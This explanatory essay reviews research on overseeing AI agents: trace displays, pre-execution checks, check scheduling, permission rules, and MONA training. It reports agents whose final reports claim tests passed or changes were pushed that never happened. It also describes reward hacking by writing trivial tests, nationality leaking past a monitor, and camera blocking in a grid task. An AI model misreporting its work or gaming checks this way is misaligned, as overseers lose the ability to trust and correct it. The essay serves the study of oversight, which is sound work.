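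Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tested how complete such accounts are. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and compared the agents' plans, their final reports, and the software's automatic logs. Some sessions lacked a plan or a report, so each comparison covers only some of the sessions.

The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports have to leave things out, since a complete one would be as long as the log. But the share of actions they covered was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer can't take a short report as a sign of trouble.

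On average, agents also did not carry out 27.7% of their planned steps. Dropping a step can be reasonable, because an agent may learn something that makes it unnecessary. Sessions that departed further from the plan were no more likely to need correction afterwards.

The agents' reports are a bigger concern. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to resemble the log more than the plan. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted everything into six broad kinds of action, such as reading files and running commands. But it suggests that a match between the plan and the report is weak evidence that the agent did what it planned.

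Some reports included results that the agent had no basis for. One stated "All tests pass", but the log showed that the agent had only searched through the test files and had never run the tests. Another stated that the agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that would do so.

Having another AI system make the comparison doesn't necessarily solve this. The two researchers checked by hand 99 claims that an AI model had compared with the logs. The model had found support for 66, but the researchers found support for only 36. They had chosen the sample to include every type of verdict, so these figures don't show how often reports are wrong in general. The figures do show that the model accepted too many of the agents' claims, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

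For the storage plan, a message such as "copies verified" could mean that the agent compared the text, counted the rows or did neither. The approver needs to see the log entry for the check, including the command the agent ran and its output.

### What people conclude from a trace

A fuller trace of an agent's work gives people more to check, but it can also lead them to believe that a wrong result is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

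In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

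The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People then judged whether the answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers judged accurately | Right answers judged accurately | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
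| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". People did worst on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, the display that emphasized the process most. But each display came with different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may just have been harder.

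This result doesn't count against every kind of process check. Asking whether a plan looks like a sensible way to do the task isn't one of the five questions, and a plan can look sensible and still contain an untested assumption. People did better with the display that listed requirements and assumptions, which was closer to the fourth question. But some found it hard to follow without the sequence of steps, and they went back to the full trace more often.

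In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the published averages, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace.

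The new display did change how confident people were. With the ordinary trace, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.64 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 when they accepted a right one, so lower confidence was some indication that an accepted answer was wrong. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so lower confidence no longer indicated this.

These averages come from few judgements, and the true increase in misplaced confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Participants could also search the web and sometimes did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. The researchers suspect the green check marks made people more confident. A requirement got a check mark if the trace recorded it as complete, even when the agent had made a mistake. In the storage plan, the requirement "copies compared with originals"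 would get a check mark.

### AI overseers and detailed traces

AI overseers can make the opposite mistake and reject good work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models reviewed restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the excerpts always included a review that revealed the problem.

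The recommendation came with no trace, a short trace or a detailed trace that described checking each requirement. A fourth version added a claim to have rechecked one requirement. Wrong recommendations always broke that requirement, so the claim was false in those cases. The researchers analysed 4,551 judgements.

When the excerpts didn't identify the restaurant they described, adding a detailed trace reduced the share of wrong recommendations that overseers accepted from 1.4% to 0%, but increased the share of good recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

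To find out whether the overseers had become less able to recognise errors or just more suspicious, Chen and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects, and F is the share of good ones it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling good recommendations from bad, and a lower c means it is more willing to reject any recommendation. Overseers were more suspicious with the detailed trace, as c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, but d′ hardly changed (2.42 without a trace and 2.66 with it).

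Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Half the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, and at that rate the detailed trace is better only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5% were wrong and the overseers behaved the same way, a missed error would have to do about 285 times as much harm.

When the reviews had no labels, the overseer's stated reason for about 60% of false alarms was that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated this reason. In the three models most prone to false alarms, the labels reduced the false alarm rate by 21 to 32 percentage points on the most detailed traces. These models still raised more false alarms as the traces became more detailed, partly because they treated anything the reviews didn't confirm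 as a failure.

The other two models, both from Anthropic, were much less affected by the traces, so a company can't assume that a result for one AI overseer applies to another. It also can't rely on an overseer's reported confidence to identify false alarms. The model that raised the most false alarms reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

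Labels would be easy to add to the storage plan. Next to "copies verified", the company could show which tables the agent checked, which command it ran and whether it compared row counts or text. An overseer, human or AI, could then see that the agent had checked only the number of rows.

The finding that detailed traces didn't hide errors is less reassuring for this plan. The AI overseers always had the review that contradicted a wrong recommendation, so even a false claim of verification didn't mislead them. To get equivalent evidence here, someone would have to open both the original table and the copy and compare a long entry with its shortened version.

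## Trying the plan out and choosing where to stop

Approvers can discover many of a plan's effects without having to predict them, by letting part of the plan happen where it does no harm, or in a form that people can undo, and then looking at the result. For example, they can find a cut-off sentence in a copied table by opening the copy while the original still exists.

### Ways to observe a consequence

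In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for having users check the effects of an AI agent's action after it runs, instead of judging the action beforehand. Their software lets users undo an action and limits the damage the action can do.

There are at least three other ways to observe a consequence. One is a dry run, in which software works out what an instruction would do without carrying it out. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of a nuclear inspector who asks a robot why it can't go to a particular spot. The robot's software processes an instruction to go there as if it were going to carry it out, finds that the spot is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow, and reports this without moving the robot.

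With a test copy, the agent actually carries out the step, but on a duplicate of the data and programs. In a staged release, it first acts on a small part of the real system, such as one table or one office.

| Method | What people can observe | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Which items the step would touch, and which rules would stop it | Anything the software doesn't calculate, such as what a colleague's program will do next month |
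| Test copy | Immediate effects on the duplicated data and programs | Effects on people and systems outside the copy, and effects that appear after the test |
| Staged release | Real effects on a few tables or users | Rare faults, problems that arise only at full scale, and effects slower than the trial |
| Reversible action, judged afterwards | Real effects at full scale | Effects that appear after the chance to undo has passed |

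Engineers can sometimes avoid waiting for a delayed effect by setting a test copy's clock forward. In the storage example, they could move the date forward 35 days and run the quarterly report, but only if they already know the report exists. No staff use the test copy, so nobody will ask about a missing table.

Effects on other people are often the hardest to undo. An agent may be able to delete a message it has sent, but the recipient may already have read it. How much can be undone also depends on the agent's tools. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of agents that use computers that two sets of possible actions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how reversible they are. A company could give its agent a command that renames database tables and withhold the one that deletes them.

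A staged release can easily miss a rare fault, just as a short record of clean runs can. If the copying tool damages 5% of tables, a trial on ten picked at random has about a 40% chance of including a damaged one, and the company would need to try 45 to raise that chance to 90%. Someone who suspects a problem with long text could do better by choosing the tables with the longest entries, but somebody still has to read the text in either case.

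### Running a command before approving it

The words of a command often don't determine its effects. For example, "make clean" runs whatever clean-up instructions a software project contains. These may delete only temporary files, or they may delete the source code, and an approver who reads only the command can't tell which.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each of an agent's commands before an AI approver decides whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network and runs the command. It then gives the approver a short report of what changed, which protected files the command read and where it tried to connect. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. If the approver rejects it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

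The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The table shows how the same approver did with different information.

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
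|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations did, since the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But predictions left the approver unsure about harmless commands, so it blocked most of those too. Running the command mainly helped the approver approve safe work.

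Wu and colleagues got worse results when the agent judged effects afterwards. They tested this with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it decide whether to undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. Only 22.5% ended safely with the job done, compared with 60.8% under Caper. In a second set of tasks, some of the harm came from leaked passwords and keys, which nobody can take back once an agent has sent them. YoloFS normally has a person review the changes before they become final, so these results are stronger evidence against letting agents judge their own work than against undoing changes.

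In one test, a user asked for a database migration, but the agent's command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked the command because data seemed to be disappearing and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

A report like this would help less with the storage plan, because the database is supposed to shrink when the agent deletes the originals, and the copies look like a backup. Caper also observes only one run of each command, so it can miss effects that depend on the date or on chance.

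### The storage plan with two changes

Two changes would protect the company from both the shortened text and the forgotten report:

1. List the database tables that nobody has read for 60 days.
2. Copy those tables to cheaper storage.
3. Compare the full contents of each copy with the original, and stop if anything differs.
4. Rename the originals, and keep backing them up.
5. Wait 100 days, and restore the name of any table that somebody turns out to need.
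6. Repeat the comparison, then delete the remaining originals.
7. Point the nightly backup at the new location and report the savings.

For step 3, software can compute a short code, called a checksum, for each original entry and its copy. If the two texts differ, their codes almost certainly will too. The codes for the long entries won't match, so the agent stops on the first day with nothing lost, and nobody has to guess which kind of damage to look for. But the software must read the originals directly, because if it reads them through the faulty copying tool, it may get the shortened text both times and report a match.

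Renaming a table makes any program that looks for it under its old name fail while the data still exists. The quarterly report is a week late this time and comes 98 days after the previous one, so a wait of 100 days is long enough to include it and anything else that people do at least once every 100 days. When the report fails on day 35, someone restores the table's old name and staff run the report again.

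This requires 100 more days of storage, and a report may fail on a busy morning. Some programs may also skip a missing table without reporting an error, so the company should record every attempt to use an old name. A table that staff need only for a yearly tax return could still pass the test. Staff could then find everything they need in the checked copy, provided they know where it is.

This plan still relies on some foresight, since whoever chose 100 days was thinking of quarterly work. But they didn't need to know about this particular report.

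### Forecasts made by machines

Some actions are hard to try out. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to click "Purchase" on a live website. Before the agent clicks, another program, which researchers call a world model, predicts the page that would come next. The agent changes its plan if the predicted page shows an error or an unexpected charge.

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that an agent will use them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave nine AI models an exact copy of their environment to try actions in. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes into place. With the copy available, the average success rate fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points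 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

GPT-5 did gain on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. It used the simulator in only about a fifth of all its attempts, but more frequent use did not guarantee success. Llama 4 Maverick used it in more than 99% of attempts, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory, performance dropped further. Agents often simulated repeatedly without making progress. All nine models are much weaker than current ones, and the two that gained were the newest, so today's agents may do better.

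Later evidence on safety is also mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four newer models with a check that forecast each action's consequences and blocked those that looked risky. On office-style tasks, the check raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. However, the models processed about six times as much text, and one model's task score fell by 8 points. On simulated household tasks, the share of attempts that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three.

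The forecasts tended to miss more risks when they extended beyond the next action. This is a serious weakness for plans like the storage clean-up, where the harm comes weeks later.

A higher safety score also didn't prove that the forecasts were right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one model's forecasts with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task score fell by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts produced a safety score of 90.1 but a task score of 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Anyone evaluating such a check should therefore test it with deliberately wrong forecasts too.

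### Overseers scored by replay

In real work, people rarely find out what would have happened if an overseer had decided differently. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, solved this with a simulated online shop that they could reset to any earlier moment. An AI overseer watched an agent handle refunds, orders and stock. Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, the overseer could allow it or replace it with another. The overseer could intervene once per run and didn't know whether the run would succeed.

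The researchers then restored the shop to that moment. They let the agent continue five times after the overseer's action and five times after its own, and calculated

effect = success rate with the overseer's action − success rate with the agent's action

If the agent succeeds in all five runs with the replacement and in one of five without it, the effect is 100% minus 20%, or 80 percentage points. Subtracting the 20% accounts for runs in which the agent recovers by itself.

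Five overseers each watched 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed. Each intervened in at least 59 of the failing runs and raised the success rate on those runs by 31 to 46 points. Four raised at most three false alarms in the 25 good runs, and the fifth raised eight. With five points deducted for each interruption, their average scores over all 87 runs ranged from 18 to 29. These overseers were therefore much better at noticing trouble than at choosing an action that fixed it.

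A model that could explain a failure afterwards was not always as good at preventing one. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it suggested a correction after seeing a whole run and knowing it had failed, but by 31 points when it watched the same runs live. Most of its live interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. Of the four models tested both ways, only this one showed a clear gap. Even so, a company choosing an AI overseer should test it on decisions it has to make before the outcome is known, because skill at reviewing old incidents may not carry over to preventing new ones.

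The shop could score each run immediately because every task had a known right result. If a replay ended on the day of the deletion, the original storage plan would count as a success.

### When a forecast covers only what the sensors show

Even a perfectly accurate forecast can mislead people if it covers the wrong thing. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine training an AI model to predict what cameras will show, then searching for plans whose predicted pictures look good. One such plan might be to tamper with the cameras. The pictures would look good, as predicted, but people would learn nothing from them about what was really happening.

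The model may have had to represent the tampering internally to predict the pictures. The researchers call such information latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it. Christiano gives a simpler example in the talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model trained to predict the next frame of a video may work out the positions and speeds of the objects in it, although it outputs only a picture.

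One solution is to ask the model questions and reward correct answers, but people can reward only the answers they can check. A model could get full reward by reporting what it has worked out, or by saying what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two methods give the same answers during training, but they differ when the cameras mislead people and a correct answer matters most.

The storage plan involves no tampering, but it has a similar gap. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that the row counts will match, that there will always be 30 backups and that the bill will fall. If it can also predict the exact size of each copy, it may have represented the fact that the tool shortens long text. An approver who sees only those first three forecasts won't learn that the text is being shortened.

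Comparing the contents works like adding another camera. It exposes this fault, but the company's measurements could still all miss other faults. Eliciting latent knowledge would be valuable because it could reveal problems people hadn't thought to measure.

### How often to check

Trying a plan out works only if someone checks the results in time. Checking after every step is tedious, but a user who checks only at the end may have to redo most of the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of when to check as a problem of saving time.

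They first watched eight people use agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps in order until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. If every step takes the same time to inspect and redo, the expected time from one check onwards is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

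Here i is the last step the user has confirmed, and the user next checks after step j. The check takes time c, and P is the chance that every step since i is right. The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j, and Pₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. Inspecting one step takes time d, explaining the fix takes f, and redoing one step takes r. V is the expected time from a given step onwards if the user makes all later checks at the best points. A computer finds those points by working backwards from the end of the task.

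Consider an invented task with two steps, where a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 60. The time for explaining a fix can be left out, because it doesn't affect which schedule is best. If the agent gets each step right 80% of the time and the user checks after each one, the expected extra time per step, t, satisfies

t = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + t)

This gives 28.75 seconds per step, or 57.5 for both. The table compares this with a single check at the end.

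| Chance that each step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.5 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| 90% | 36.7 seconds | 33.8 seconds |

The extra check saves more time than it takes with the less reliable agent, but not with the more reliable one. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got steps right 70% of the time or less, and only one check, at the end, when it got them right 99% of the time. In their model, if a few steps are unusually error-prone, the best schedule has more checks around them.

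To test the model, the researchers had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred the model's schedule, and seven preferred checking at the end.

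Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the agent went wrong late. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, so the average time saved would be smaller with an agent that often makes none.

The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check, which the silent-defect study gives good reason to doubt. It counts only time, so for a very reliable agent it would put the storage plan's only check at the end, after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors besides time to the model and requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

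For a step that nobody can undo, a simple test is whether

q × e × H > c

where q is the chance of a fault, e is the chance that the check finds it, H is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the copies are faulty, and a $50 comparison would find the fault 90% of the time. The comparison is worthwhile if losing the text would cost more than about $5,600. Counting rows can't detect shortened text, so e is zero for that fault and the count isn't worth making on that account, however cheap it is.

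### Rules that people set in advance

A company can also decide, before seeing any plan, where an agent must stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other designs. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

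One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
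| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action was still statistically significant, but the difference from automated review was not.

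The rules themselves allowed few unrequested actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The AI reviewer also passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, who approved nearly half of them.

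People who had set rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. It's unclear why. The two groups weren't judging the same set of actions, because people who had set rules were asked only about those for which they had chosen "ask". The simulation also had no real consequences, which may have made everyone more willing to say yes.

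Some "ask" rules made sense, because the user's task required some spending, sending and deleting. But the task required no actions involving private information, so a "never" rule there would have blocked two unrequested actions without blocking any required ones. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, though they had to choose without knowing what would come up that day.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as letting an agent message one particular person freely but having it ask before messaging anyone else. For reversible actions, an agent could also show a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and offer a way to undo the action afterwards.

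For the storage clean-up, "ask before deleting" would leave the decision to a manager who has just seen the projected savings. A more useful rule would be "never delete a table unless its copy matches and the table has spent 100 days under a new name". Software can enforce this rule without anyone's approval, and the people who write the rule can consult the staff who use the tables before any agent proposes a plan.

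## Training agents on what an overseer expects to work

A rule about deleting tables limits what an agent may do, but the agent will keep proposing the kinds of plan that its training favoured. Developers can also train the agent on an overseer's forecasts. The overseer estimates how useful a proposed step will be, without waiting to see its results, and training makes the agent more likely to take steps with high estimates.

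An overseer who leaves something out of their mental picture then causes a different kind of harm. Suppose the storage agent can choose between two copying tools, one of which shortens long text. Shortened copies take up less space, so if developers reward the agent for the money it saves, it will learn to prefer the tool that loses text. If they reward it for what an overseer expects, and the overseer doesn't know how the tools differ, both choices earn the same score. Training then favours neither tool, and the agent might still pick the one that loses text.

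### From approved actions to graded steps

Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the moves that the person thinks are good, even when other moves are better. Christiano recognised that this limits the agent, since an action has to look good to both the agent and the person, but he expected milder failures. A careless overseer would produce a half-hearted agent, which is less dangerous than one working hard towards the wrong goal.

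Ought made a similar case in 2022 for supervising how a system works instead of what it achieves. Some results, such as the effects of a policy decades from now, arrive too late to learn from. Others are easy to fake, because a system rewarded for good measurements may learn to tamper with whatever produces them. Ought also expected strong pressure to train on results anyway, because developers can almost always raise a system's score on a given measure by training the whole system on that measure. The system's separate parts then stop doing the jobs they were designed for.

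The first experiments used mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers could get those answers right with less labelling than feedback on each step. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a close approximation of it.

Lightman and colleagues then tried step-by-step feedback on a larger scale. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that people judged whether each step of a solution was correct, and the researchers used those judgements to train a verifier, a model that assesses solutions. Training a verifier only on final answers rewards it for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Training it on steps improved performance by about 8% more, though the labelling took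 a lot of work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautions that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

There is reason to doubt that step-level checking extends from algebra to agents' plans, because whether an agent's action is good usually depends on what happens afterwards. Someone checking a line of algebra doesn't have to forecast anything, since the line is valid or invalid as it stands. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers who extended step-level scoring to agents had to estimate each action's worth from eventual outcomes.

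Researchers in mathematics also began grading steps by their outcomes, in their case to save labour. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that have a model continue from a step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. These methods need no human graders, but the score no longer depends on anyone's foresight. *LeanPRM* itself takes its grades from software that checks proofs, and no such software exists for most business decisions. Grading steps also doesn't fully prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high training score through behaviour its designers didn't want. According to *VeriGate* (2026), agents trained directly on a model that scores steps can learn to exploit that model's flaws.

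### Removing later rewards from the score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that keeps observed results out of the overseer's estimate. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", optimizes one step at a time, while the overseer who scores each step looks ahead.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to behave in ways that earned high totals. The two methods score a step differently:

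ordinary score = r₁ + E[γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

MONA score = r₁ + A

r₁ is the reward for the step itself, and r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards for later steps, up to the end of the task. E is the average over the ways the task might continue, and γ, which is at most 1, can make distant rewards count for less. A, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

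Both scores take the future into account, but the MONA score does so only through the overseer's estimate. The ordinary score includes the rewards that the agent goes on to collect, so training strengthens any early action that leads to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why it does.

Farquhar and colleagues designed this method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught. If training doesn't credit the first step with later rewards, those rewards can't reinforce it.

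Their theorem states this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could raise the agent's score. An ordinary agent choosing an action has such an incentive over every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces the chain of causes from the action to later situations and then to later rewards, which count toward the action's score in ordinary training but not in MONA.

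The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. It also describes what training encourages and doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent could acquire a long-term goal in some other way, or unintentionally carry out the first half of a hack because that step happened to look good.

### Tests, loans and a camera

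The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Both methods used the same feedback on each task, but only ordinary training let later rewards affect earlier steps.

In the first task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The test grade counted one-tenth as much as the code score. The invented numbers below show why that matters.

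| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it compares the totals, whereas MONA compares only the scores for the tests, which are equal. If trivial tests were also more often correct, even MONA would favour them slightly.

The ordinary agent was hacking strongly after about 500 rounds of training. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The agent scored well on its own tests but badly on the researchers' better, hidden tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had also told the model to program badly, because it was already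 too good at such problems to improve much.

The second task concerned invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application, then decided whether to accept it after seeing only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while their income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent earned 1 for a decision that matched the data and −1 for any other, so the best average it could get without using nationality was

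0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored well above it. The monitor gave both agents almost no penalty, averaging below 0.002 out of 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinary agent's summaries were conveying the applicant's nationality in a form that the monitor did not detect.

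The evidence suggests that the penalty did not teach the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still avoided them. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a clean monitoring record as proof that an agent followed the approved process.

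The third task took place on a small grid, where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with a box first, then push in two and collect two rewards. Heath (2026) calculated the final rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from data the original researchers had released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
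|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always hacked, and it learned to do the task properly. This rules out the possibility that MONA agents behave well only because they never discover the hack.

No human overseer made forecasts in these experiments. Language models graded the tests and the loan summaries, and the researchers calculated approval in the camera task from a program that already solved it as intended. The experiments are good evidence about what happens when later rewards stop shaping earlier steps, but they don't show whether people can forecast well enough to train a useful agent, given limits such as the difficulty of imagining two moving things at once.

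### Noisy forecasts

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of poor foresight in the camera task by adding random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent did the task as intended less reliably. The researchers could compensate by training the agent on outcomes a few steps ahead instead of one. Even with large errors, they found a number of steps at which the agent usually succeeded without hacking.

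The training has to look far enough ahead for the agent to learn the task, but not so far that it learns the hack. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, the hack needed more steps, so they could let the training look further ahead. Real-world developers wouldn't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

An agent trained without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than one trained with very noisy approval. This fits the method, which gets most of its safety from short-sighted training and most of its competence from the overseer's foresight.

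Random errors are a lenient test because they don't all point the same way, whereas an overseer who has never heard of the quarterly report will misjudge every plan that affects it in the same direction. Heath came closer to testing this by replacing the calculated approval with scores from two simple models that had learned from examples, one to recognise intended behaviour and one to recognise hacking. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, so the absence of hacking doesn't show that learned overseers are safe. Heath also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once.

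### Why observed results have to stay out

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's guess about how useful a step would be with a measurement. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to decide by nationality because these produced better results.

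Approval can depend on results to different degrees. The researchers list six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | It rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | It rules out plans whose point the overseer can't see |
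| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without reporting that a hack produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task for real | This is ordinary training again |

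Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. They haven't tested the whole list, and Heath's experiments cover only part of it.

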